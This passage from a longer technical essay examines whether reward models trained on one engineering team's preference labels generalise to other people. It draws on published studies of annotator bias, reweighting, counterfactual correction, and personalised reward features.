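- The last term measures how much the choices differ. f_S and f_T are the labels that home engineers and outsiders would give, and the term is the average difference between them on the same inputs. We can average over the home inputs or the outside ones, and the bound uses whichever gives the smaller figure. This is preference shift.

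If a reward model's error rate is 10% on the team's own preferences, and outsiders judging the same tasks differ from the team on 20% of pairs, the model's error rate on the outsiders' preferences is at most 30%.

Ben-David and colleagues expected the last term to be small in practice and focused mostly on the middle one. Their opening example was a spam filter adapted from one group of users to a new user, which assumes that people generally agree about what spam is. The dispute here is whether engineers at different companies agree in the same way about good code.

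They also derived a more practical version of the bound. It replaces d₁ with a measure that counts only the differences a given type of model could detect, and the last term with λ, the lowest total error that any single model of that type could achieve on the two settings together. A company could estimate the difference in tasks without outside labels by training a classifier to tell its own prompts and outputs from outside ones. If the classifier did little better than guessing, the tasks would be similar. Estimating λ takes labels from both sides, so a company can look for covariate shift on its own but can't look for preference shift without asking people elsewhere what they would choose.

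These bounds are upper limits on the reward model's error. A high upper limit doesn't prove that the model will fail at another company, since the actual error could be far lower. But we can also find a lower limit. Suppose engineers at two companies judge the same 100 pairs and reach opposite verdicts on 20 of them. The reward model has to score one output in each pair higher, so on each of those 20 pairs it is wrong for one of the companies. Its error rates for the two companies must therefore add up to at least 20%.

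A model that is wrong on 5% of pairs at the company that supplied its training labels would be wrong on at least 15% at the other company. A larger model or a longer training run can't lower that minimum. Training on both companies' labels can spread the errors more evenly, perhaps at 10% each, but it can't reduce the total unless the model also takes as input which company it is serving.

The 20% refers to each company's settled view, such as the majority verdict of its engineers. Individual engineers at the same company also disagree, as OpenAI's labelers did. Anyone measuring disagreement between two companies would have to subtract the disagreement within each.

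### Models that recognise their annotators

Published work doesn't give this figure for engineering teams, so most of the evidence that annotator pools differ comes from other kinds of people and tasks. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, ran the most direct test of whether models pick up the habits of the people who produced their training data. They trained BERT, a small language model of the time, on each of three language-understanding datasets whose questions or sentences were written by paid workers.

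First they gave the model the identity of each example's writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy also rose on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that gain was small enough to be due to chance. Then they trained the model to predict the writer from the text alone. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect, for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for those on MNLI.

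They also tested whether the model could handle examples by writers it had not seen in training. For OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five writers each, and accuracy fell every time, by 12 to 23 percentage points compared with a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in about half the cases.

Geva and colleagues tested whether new writers' questions were simply harder. They moved between 10% and 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training set, keeping the set's total size the same. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed for MNLI. The gains on the first two datasets shouldn't have been so large if the questions were just harder.

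These workers wrote text rather than choosing between outputs, so the result is weak evidence about explicit comparisons. It is more relevant to corrections, where an engineer has written part of the preferred version and may have left a recognisable style in it. MNLI, the exception, had about 400,000 examples from 380 writers, whereas OpenBookQA had about 5,500 examples from 84 writers, a few of whom wrote most of them. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and more even spread of writers made the model more robust. They recommend testing on data from people who contributed nothing to the training set. For an engineering team, those people would have to work elsewhere, because a new colleague would have the same house style.

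*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* found that strong reward models trained on preference labels from weaker models could look successful on the dataset they had learned from but fail to generalise to other preference datasets. The labels came from models rather than a team of people, but a team that tests its reward model only on its own data could miss the same failure.

### Opinions, nationality and dialect

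Other studies measure whose views a trained model matches. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They scored how closely the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers matched the distribution of answers in each of 60 demographic groups, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

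The models are long out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. OpenAI's base model davinci, trained only on internet text, scored 0.801 for closeness to people earning less than $30,000 a year and 0.777 for closeness to those earning $100,000 or more. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, was closer to the higher earners (0.708) than to the lower earners (0.692). The tuned OpenAI models were also closer to liberal and well-educated people than to others, which fits what OpenAI had reported about its InstructGPT labelers.

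Santurkar and colleagues warned against concluding that the labelers' opinions had found their way into the models, because OpenAI had not disclosed the people or data behind its commercial models. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the untuned ones. Text-davinci-003 moved away from every income group, not just the poorer ones, at least partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, which few groups of people would do.

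*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applied the same poll questions to reward models, converting their scores for the possible answers into a distribution of opinions. When demographic groups were ranked by how closely their opinions matched a model's, the order was similar for every reward model. This supports the claim that reward models match some people's opinions better than others'. It is weaker evidence that each model takes on the opinions of its own annotators, since different annotator pools might then have produced different orders. The pattern may come from training on similar internet text, or on preference datasets that many developers share.

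The best evidence about the people themselves comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which collected conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Participants were asked to choose their own topics and rate up to four models' answers to their opening message. The ranking of models changed with the raters. Compared with their overall ranks, Llama-7b was seven places lower among participants in Asia, Mistral-7b was seven places higher among those in Africa, and PaLM 2 was four places lower among those in the United States.

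Some of these changes seem to reflect differences in what people liked, because the researchers found that participants who asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers. Other changes could reflect what people talked about.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a choice much like a developer's choice of annotators. They drew panels of participants at random, let each panel pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Models picked by 100 American men tended to suit the US population less well than models picked by 100 representative Americans. Models picked by 100 white Americans did slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white, which an average over all users would not have shown. Even the most popular model was the participant's first choice only 45% of the time when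 it was among the models on offer.

The panels chose between finished models, and nobody trained a reward model on their ratings. PRISM therefore shows that the choice of raters can change which model is rated best, but not how much of a panel's preferences a reward model would learn.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models. They machine-translated 1,843 RewardBench items into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. On average, the reward models were 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better answer on the translated items than on the originals, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 gave higher scores to replies in mainstream white American English than to replies in African American Language.

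Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets that developers use, and they suggest that this explains part of the drop in accuracy. They did not trace the drop to any annotator's taste. They assume that translation leaves the right answer unchanged, so their accuracy test measures how well reward models judge unfamiliar text, a case of covariate shift. The translation software may also have produced some unnatural sentences. On a separate set of texts written by people, the results were mixed, and slightly more of the reward models favoured African American Language than favoured mainstream English.

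### Does code vary as much as opinion?

Someone who favours using one team can fairly reply that these studies looked for disagreement where it was easiest to find. Kirk and colleagues encouraged participants to discuss their values and controversial subjects. Santurkar and colleagues used questions with no right answer. Mire and colleagues removed the programming items from RewardBench because translating programming keywords could break the code. Engineers with very different views about religion may still agree that a program shouldn't crash.

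PRISM itself offers some support for this reply. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and the ratings varied widely. If code is mostly about factual matters, such as whether a function returns the right result, b should be smaller for code than for political opinions.

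That reply is strongest for correctness, because engineers can often run a program to see whether it works, which gives them evidence about u that doesn't depend on the team's taste. It is weaker for qualities such as readability and maintainability, which no test can settle. People can also agree that a quality is important and still disagree about which program has more of it. When developers rejected CodeRabbit's comments on maintainability, a common reason was that the comments clashed with the project's own coding practices.

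A small b would lower the floor on the combined error, since fewer pairs would be in dispute, but it would be no easier to detect from inside the team. The reply also covers only a reward model for code. If the company used the same model to train a general assistant, users would also ask the assistant about religion, politics and their families, and on those subjects the company's engineers would be another unrepresentative panel.

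## The case that the biases can be corrected

A team's choices alone can't show which of its preferences are local, so people who think the biases can be corrected want to use other information to adjust the labels or the reward model. The company knows what kind of work each engineer does, and it can run the code they judged and ask people elsewhere what they would have chosen. It could then keep the cheap, skilled labels it already has and correct only for the preferences that don't suit outsiders.

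### Reweighting the engineers

Pollsters have long had to work with samples that don't match the population. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that collecting labels is much like running a survey, and that developers should borrow survey researchers' methods. They worry about selection bias, which arises when the people most likely to take part are also more likely to give certain answers. A health insurance survey handed out in doctors' waiting rooms will reach too many insured people. A cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes may be keener than most to label photos of parking violations, and quicker to see a violation in them. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter suspect that RLHF is more exposed to this bias than older labelling tasks were, because it asks for opinions.

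Selection is stricter at a company than in either example. Engineers are in the pool because the company hired them, and it has probably taught them some of the habits in question.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter discuss three ways to reduce selection bias. Developers can recruit a wider range of labellers, though many people have no interest in labelling data. They can use training, varied examples and feedback to make labellers judge more alike, which is expensive. Or they can weight the labels they already have. A company could also ask its engineers to judge code as if it were for strangers, though it is unclear how well they would manage. The request only makes sense for explicit comparisons, since an engineer correcting code at work has to follow the company's conventions.

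Weighting uses a simple formula:

weight of a group = its share of the target population / its share of the pool

Suppose a company has 1,000 labels on pairs of programs that differ only in the length of their comments. Back-end engineers, who write server code, supplied 900 of the labels and chose long comments 20% of the time. Front-end engineers, who write user interfaces, supplied the other 100 and chose long comments 70% of the time. Overall, 25% of the labels favour long comments. If the target population is half back-end and half front-end, each back-end label gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each front-end label gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted rate is 45%. To fit a reward model, the developer multiplies each pair's loss by its weight, which moves the reward for long comments from −1.10 to −0.20.

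The correction reduces precision. A front-end label now counts nine times as much as a back-end one, so any errors in those 100 labels matter much more. Survey researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each label. Here it is 1,000²/2,778, or 360, so the company's 1,000 labels give about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting cannot represent people who are absent from the pool, because the formula would have to divide by zero. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest group, so in this example it stays between 20% and 70% whatever weights the company picks. If engineers elsewhere chose long comments 85% of the time, reweighting could never produce that figure. Reweighting also has no effect on the preference for the invented logging library if back-end and front-end engineers both choose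 it 90% of the time, because every weighting then gives 90%.

At least one machine learning study has tested weighting, on text classifiers rather than reward models. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) started from 3,000 tweets that many people had judged for offensive language. They simulated a population with two equally common types of people, one more easily offended than the other. They then deleted half of the labels from the more easily offended type and trained a classifier on all the remaining labels. They trained a second classifier after copying that type's remaining labels to restore the balance, which has the same effect as doubling their weight.

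Without the copies, the classifier's probabilities were further from the share of people who found each tweet offensive, and the error grew as the two types became more different. Adding the copies made it perform about as well as a classifier trained on a balanced pool. Copying made little difference to the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions. Hate speech was much rarer in the data, and copying didn't help there, except perhaps on the tweets that had divided the original annotators.

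Something similar could happen with reward models. In the comments example, weighting shrinks the gap in reward from 1.10 to 0.20 but doesn't change which program the model ranks first, since 25% and 45% are both below half. The smaller gap matters when a program with long comments is better in some other way. A company that only checks how often its model ranks pairs correctly could easily miss the difference.

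The simulation was a favourable case, because Eckman and colleagues knew everyone's type and the type explained all the systematic differences between people. Real engineers may prefer long comments because of who reviewed their code in their first year, and no company is likely to record that. A developer also has to know the makeup of the target population, and national statistics cover age and education but not taste in code. In keynote slides, Eckman (2025) still listed two basic questions as needing more research: which population to weight to, and how to use the weights in training.

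### Pairs that differ in one feature

A developer who suspects a particular bias can try to correct it with counterfactual pairs, in which the two outputs differ only in the suspect feature. The developer takes an existing output, makes a second version with the feature added or removed, labels the pair as the target population would, and adds it to the training data.

In the logs where every fix also added the in-house library, the data determined only the combined reward for correctness and the library, which was 5.14. Suppose the company adds many pairs of programs that are identical except for the library, and labels half of them as wins for the library and half as losses. The library's reward falls to zero and correctness gets the full 5.14. That is too much, since the engineers' own preference for correctness was worth 2.94. The model may now undervalue readability by comparison, but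 it will no longer choose faulty code because it imports the library.

The method depends on rewriting the program so that only the library changes, which is hard if changing the library also changes how the program handles errors. The labels must also come from outside the team, because its engineers would choose the library 90% of the time.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used counterfactual pairs to measure and reduce biases in reward models. They tested five features of chatbot answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to tone it down. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that accidental effects of rewriting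 would show up in both.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves, because the vagueness questions were about language-processing research and needed some expertise.

Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of the answer pairs. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They also chose the list-like answer 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so the two rarely disagreed about lists. Three commercial language models that judged the same pairs showed a different bias, preferring the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while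 people were evenly split.

The jargon result is especially relevant to engineers' corrections. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the cases where only one answer had any. Yet the crowd workers mostly rejected jargon when nothing else differed. Some of this difference may be because the two groups weren't the same people. But Bharadwaj and colleagues also note that such features often come with other qualities in ordinary data. People may have been choosing answers that showed more knowledge, and the models learned to reward the vocabulary. In the same way, a model could learn to favour the logging library because it appeared alongside the fixes.

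To correct the biases, the researchers looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the winner. Then they trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, mixing in some ordinary examples for lists and jargon. The answers in each new pair differ in more than the feature, because the winner was already better. The model therefore learns to associate the feature with worse answers, the reverse of what it would learn about the library from the logs.

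The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
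| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so the models didn't get noticeably worse at judging answers in general. Correcting length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, also worked. The models then chose jargon about 23% of the time, close to the human rate, and their RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

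This is decent evidence that a developer can reduce a known bias with little effort, but only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly more than chance. The larger of the two is for the feature that the researchers judged themselves.

The correction may even have made the results for sycophancy and lists worse. The reward models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did, so the correction pushed them past the human rate. A company could make the same mistake if it assumed that only its own engineers insist on error checking and trained that preference out of the model, when engineers elsewhere insist on it too.

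### Labels from outsiders

A company can avoid that mistake by asking outsiders before it corrects anything. It shows them pairs of outputs that differ only in the suspect feature and subtracts their log odds of choosing the feature from the team's. The difference is an estimate of the team's bias, and the company subtracts it from the reward of every output that has the feature. Ferrara and colleagues proved that a team's own votes cannot determine this constant.

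A hundred labels from engineers at other companies are plenty to correct a habit as strong as the home team's. If those engineers choose the program with the logging library in 50 of 100 pairs, their log odds are zero. The home team's are 2.20, so the estimated habit is the difference, 2.20, with a margin of error of about 0.44 if the home estimate comes from 1,000 pairs. Before the correction, the reward model gave correct code without the library a 68% chance of beating faulty code with it. The correction raises this to 95%, or between 92% and 97% given the margin of error.

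Weak biases take far more outside labels to detect. A bias that moves an even choice to 53% adds only 0.12 to the reward, and the company would need about 1,100 labels just to distinguish it from zero. The number of people labelling also matters. If individual tastes have a standard deviation of 1 on the reward scale, an estimate from five outsiders has a typical error of 1/√5, or 0.45, however many pairs each of them judges. If all five work at the same company, the comparison measures only the difference between the two companies' habits.

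Nobody appears to have published a test of this procedure on a single team's habits, so there is no established number of labels to aim for. The nearest guide is the work by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who collected 300 judgements per feature, 1,500 in all. They recruited 300 people for each feature that crowd workers judged, so no individual's taste had much effect on the results. The sample was large enough to show that the models favoured jargon far too much, but too small to show whether the repair had helped with length, where the margin of error was 14 points either way.

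Engineers' time costs more than crowd workers'. If each judgement took 7.8 minutes, the average for the developers in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, 1,500 judgements would take 195 hours. That is about five weeks of work for one person, and it would be divided among many. It would cost much less than collecting a whole preference dataset from outsiders.

Subtraction assumes that the feature is worth the same amount everywhere and that software can detect it. An import line is easy to detect, but "more elaborate than the task needs" is not, and the right amount to subtract for it would vary from task to task. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a way to weight training data from many sources for Bradley-Terry reward models, based on a separate target dataset, and reports that the weighting worked on human preference data in a variety of settings. This approach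 may avoid the problems with subtraction. A company could use outsiders' labels as the target and give more weight to the engineers' choices that help predict them. This would still require some of the engineers to have made such choices.

### Tests and written rules

A company can label some pairs without asking for anyone's preference. If one program passes its tests and the other fails, the company can record that result instead of the engineer's choice. A formatting tool can settle disputes about layout, and a written rule, such as "use only packages that anyone can install", would settle the choice of logging library. The company then needs the engineers' preferences only for what these methods leave undecided.

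The developer can apply the same order when scoring outputs, first discarding programs that fail the tests and then using the reward model to choose among the rest. If the tests detect the fault, a faulty program that uses the library can no longer beat a correct one that doesn't.

Tests and rules can correct the biases only if they are less specific to the company than the engineers' preferences are. A company's own style guide would probably require the logging library, so enforcing it would make the problem worse. Tests also need code that runs on its own, as Paul and colleagues pointed out about code in general, and much of the code a company logs does not.

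The labels that remain are also the ones most likely to reflect preferences specific to the team. Suppose outsiders would dispute the team's choice on 10 of 100 pairs, and tests settle 70 of the other 90. The 10 disputed pairs are now a third of the remaining 30. The tests keep the team's habits from affecting judgments of correctness, but the reward model now learns from a more biased set of preferences.

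A company might hope to write enough rules that almost nothing is left to judgement. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much written principles leave to judgement. They applied 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech", to two public preference datasets about the safety of chatbot answers. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one followed each principle better, or whether there was no clear difference.

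The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs, and the annotators had to decide which one mattered more. In one conversation, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some for a résumé. The reply that offered to fix the résumé was more helpful, while the one that questioned the false claims better served the common good. In other pairs, no principle favoured either answer, so the annotators could choose on any grounds. The principles therefore left more than 15% to 20% of the choices to the annotators.

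When the principles agreed, annotators still went against them in 28.9% of cases in the first dataset and 14.4% in the second. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems a little harsh. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, and the researchers chose the 21 principles themselves, so the annotators may have been following sensible standards that weren't among them. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some answers. It went against its own reading of the principles less than 1% of the time, but that doesn't show its reading was right.

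The researchers note that adding principles leaves fewer pairs with no guidance but tends to create more conflicts. The same would be true of rules for code. A style guide can require short functions and thorough error checking, but when a program can't have both, an engineer has to choose. Unless engineers write out their reasons, the label won't show which rule they put first.

A reward model can learn how annotators settle such conflicts. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each one prevailed in a conflict, both in the annotators' choices and in those of reward models they trained on the same data. The models' rankings ordered only 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators' ranking. The conversations were about safety, so the figures may be quite different for code, where more of the rules are precise enough to check automatically.

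### Biases that nobody suspected

The main objection to these corrections is that someone has to suspect a bias before correcting it. Weighting requires a list of groups that might differ, counterfactual pairs require a named feature, and a rule against house packages requires someone to recognise them. The team's own developers are badly placed to spot such biases, because a habit that everyone around them shares looks like ordinary good practice. The five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were all familiar weaknesses of language models, and several had already been studied. Nobody has compiled a similar list of the habits of a particular engineering team.

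The best reply is that outsiders can find biases without knowing what to look for. The company asks them to label a random sample of its ordinary pairs, rather than pairs built around a suspect feature, and someone then reads the pairs on which they and the team disagree. If the responses the team preferred in those pairs repeatedly use the logging library, the company has found a habit it didn't suspect, and can then measure and correct it. Good records of where each label came from would make the search easier.

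This works better for common habits than for rare ones. A sample of 300 random pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a habit that decides 1% of the team's choices. But people often disagree even without such a habit. If outsiders agreed with the team about as often as OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another, around 73% of the time, there would be about 80 disputed pairs to read. A habit that decides 10% of choices would account for up to 30 of them and be hard to miss, but one that decides 1% would account for about three, which a reader would probably attribute to taste.

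So the reply is good for common habits but weak for rare ones. It also changes the original proposal, because the company needs people from several other organisations to judge its engineers' work, and to do so again whenever the team's tools or tasks change.

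## The case for keeping the reward specific to the team

Correcting a team's biases makes sense only if a single reward would suit everyone the model is meant to serve. There may be no such reward when competent people want different things from the same task. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reward function that ignores who is choosing is "unlikely to be a good design choice" when people are likely to disagree. On this view, the home team's preference for its logging library needs no correcting, because it is right for that team even if it is wrong for others, and a developer should give each team its own reward.

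### Pooling two groups that disagree

Suppose a developer trains one reward model on equal numbers of labels from two groups, the home engineers and a group of outsiders. Both groups compare a program that uses the home engineers' library with one that doesn't. The home engineers choose the program with the library 90% of the time, and the outsiders choose it 10% of the time. Half the labels favour the library, so the fitted difference in reward between the programs is zero, which is wrong for both groups. Separate models would have given the program with the library a reward difference of 2.20 for the home engineers and −2.20 for the outsiders.

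A policy that serves both groups without knowing who is asking will satisfy users half the time, whichever program it writes. If it knows the group, it can satisfy them 90% of the time. Barreto and colleagues describe this as a game in which the player picks an output either before or after learning who the user is. If p is the probability that a given user prefers the first output, the best possible success rates are

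before: max(E[p], 1 − E[p])
after: E[max(p, 1 − p)]

where E is the average over users. The second figure is never lower than the first, but the two are equal when everyone leans the same way. If the outsiders had chosen the library 60% of the time, the policy should write the library version for everybody, and knowing the group would gain nothing on this choice. So the argument for separate rewards is strongest where groups want opposite things. Differences of degree matter less, though they can still tip the balance when the library competes with something else, such as correctness.

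In practice, a pooled reward model may score one option well above the other when engineers disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the difference in reward between two responses was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if the reward models were trained on every annotator's label rather than just the majority's. A policy trained against such a model could learn to consistently use the library, or consistently avoid it, when the labels were evenly split.

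In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) keep a single reward model but use synthetic judgements to estimate where users might disagree, and adjust the margin between the two rewards accordingly. They report that the model's predictions then match users' aggregate preferences better, but for the library the best aggregate answer is still zero.

### Ordinary preference learning is a voting rule

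Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when its annotators want different things. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model, such as which company an annotator works for. They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how well it does against all the others:

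BC(a) = the average, over the other outputs b, of P(a preferred to b)

Output a gets a higher reward than output b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to assign any reward to any output.

The reward model fits the data best when each output's predicted share of wins against the others equals its actual share. An output's predicted share rises with its reward, so outputs that win more often must end up with higher rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't affect this order.

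The consequences can be odd. Suppose a program has three versions: L uses the home team's library, S uses a standard logger that anyone can install, and N doesn't log at all. Home engineers supply 60% of the labels and always prefer L to S and S to N. Outsiders supply the other 40%. They prefer S to N and put L last because it won't run on their machines.

| Program | Share preferring it to L | Share preferring it to S | Share preferring it to N | Average |
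|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| S | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| N | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels gives S the highest reward. It predicts that 58% of labels will favour S over L, but only 40% do. If the developer leaves N out of the data, L gets the highest reward instead. S may well be the better compromise, but the policy uses that logger only because the developer happened to include N, a program that nobody ranks first.

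The home engineers could also game the result by pretending to prefer no logging to the standard logger. The average for S would then fall to 40%, and L would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. This would be a real concern if several companies pooled their labels and each wanted the shared model to suit its own engineers.

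A count of choices also ignores how much each choice matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks users of its college admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The majority gains a little convenience, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college. Similarly, the logging library saves the home engineers a little work but leaves outsiders with code that doesn't run.

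Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference learning ranks outputs by their average value to people if the differences between people behave like random noise, with the same distribution for every output. A habit shared by one organisation's engineers doesn't meet this condition, because it favours particular outputs. They also proved that no method that uses only the comparisons can recover the average ranking in every case. A developer therefore needs information about who made each choice or how much it mattered to them.

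### Clusters, latent variables and reward features

The simplest way to use that information is to train one reward model per company. If the important divisions cut across companies, the developer can instead cluster annotators by their choices and train one model per cluster. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents clustering as a compromise between a single model for everyone, which fits badly, and one for each user, which is impractical. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried two clusters on a dataset of summary comparisons. With Meta's language model LLaMA3 8B, the clustered version predicted people's choices better than a single reward model did, and the difference was statistically significant.

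Clusters have hard edges, and a newcomer may not fit any of them. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaced them with a short list of numbers, z, that describes a person's tastes. One network, the encoder, reads a few pairs that the person has labelled and estimates z. The reward model then takes z as an extra input:

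P(A preferred to B, given z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

The developer trains the two networks together, and the data only have to show which labels came from the same person.

Poddar and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response on several qualities. They simulated users who each cared about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two such users, an ordinary reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of their choices, no better than guessing, while the variational model predicted 74.8%. With four users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary data. The variational model still beat the ordinary one when a quarter of the labels that its encoder read were wrong.

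These results don't show that the method works for new users because, as Barreto and colleagues point out, the simulated users in the test were the same ones whose preferences had trained the model. Poddar and colleagues say they had to invent users because no large, realistic dataset of diverse preferences existed.

Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed their own method with newcomers in mind. They write a person's reward as a weighted sum of features that everyone shares:

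r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

The model learns each φ, a feature of the prompt x and output y, from all the raters' choices. Each w is the weight that one person gives to a feature. In the logging example, one feature might measure correctness and another whether the program uses the library. The home engineers' weights would be 2.94 and 2.20, while the outsiders who dislike the library might have weights of 2.94 and −2.20. For a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights to a few of that person's choices, using logistic regression, which is well understood.

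A test of the design used 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its share of adverbs, and simulated users who liked or disliked each one. The reward model wasn't given these features. It learned 32 of its own from the choices of 60 raters and was then tested on predicting the choices of 500 new users. An ordinary reward model was right 62.6% of the time.

| Choices collected from each new user | Accuracy with reward features |
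|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Ten choices were enough to beat the ordinary model, but five or fewer left the new user worse off than no adaptation. Barreto and colleagues also tried a more complex personalised model from Park and colleagues. It predicted at most 55.4% of new users' choices after ten examples and 57.1% after a hundred, which suggests that the weighted sum's simplicity matters a good deal. They didn't test the clustered version.

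All of these users were simulated, and their tastes had exactly the form the model assumes. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used eight existing reward models, and then a set of ten, as stand-ins for groups of people, since each had learned from human choices. They held out one stand-in at a time and adapted to it with 50 examples. After they removed the examples on which almost all the stand-ins agreed, reward features matched or clearly beat the ordinary model in most cases. Barreto and colleagues mention that Shenfeld and colleagues, who proposed the same design independently, also ran a small experiment with human users.

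### Why a uniform team is a poor source of features

A reward model uses the differences between raters to learn which features to separate. A team with shared habits has few such differences, so one company's engineers may not be able to supply the features for everyone, even if newcomers only have to supply weights.

Suppose every home engineer weights correctness at 2.94 and the library at 2.20. A single feature that adds the two in those proportions explains all their choices, so the model can fit the data without separating them. An outsider who dislikes the library can then only change the weight on the combined feature. A positive weight favours correct code and the library, and a negative weight favours faulty code without it, so no weight gives the outsider correct code without the library. If some home engineers disliked the library, the model would need two features to explain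 the team's choices, and the outsider could weight them separately.

An experiment by Barreto and colleagues supports this. They took an ordinary reward model, trained without regard to who made each choice, and refitted its last layer to ten choices from each new user. Its accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as without adaptation, while the features learned from identified raters reached 70.5%. But recording each engineer's identity wouldn't help much if the engineers all chose alike.

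Their theory supports the same conclusion. It limits how far a model's error on new users can exceed its error on the training data. As in the earlier formula with τ²/n and s²/(nm), the part of the limit that comes from differences between raters shrinks only with more raters. For a fixed number of labels, the limit is lowest when each label comes from a new rater. All of this assumes that the raters are a random sample of the eventual users, which one company's engineers are not.

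Barreto and colleagues tested what happens when raters and users come from different mixes of people. Both models became less accurate, but the ordinary one lost much more accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for a company whose engineers have varied tastes. But the simulated raters' tastes were drawn at random, feature by feature, so a pool of 60 would usually include people on both sides of most questions. A pool of engineers who all learned the same house style would be a harder test.

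The sensible approach would be to learn the features from many organisations and let each team supply its own weights. The home team's engineers would then be reporting their own preferences, which they know.

### Cursor learns from its users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, already trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how users respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions with it, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

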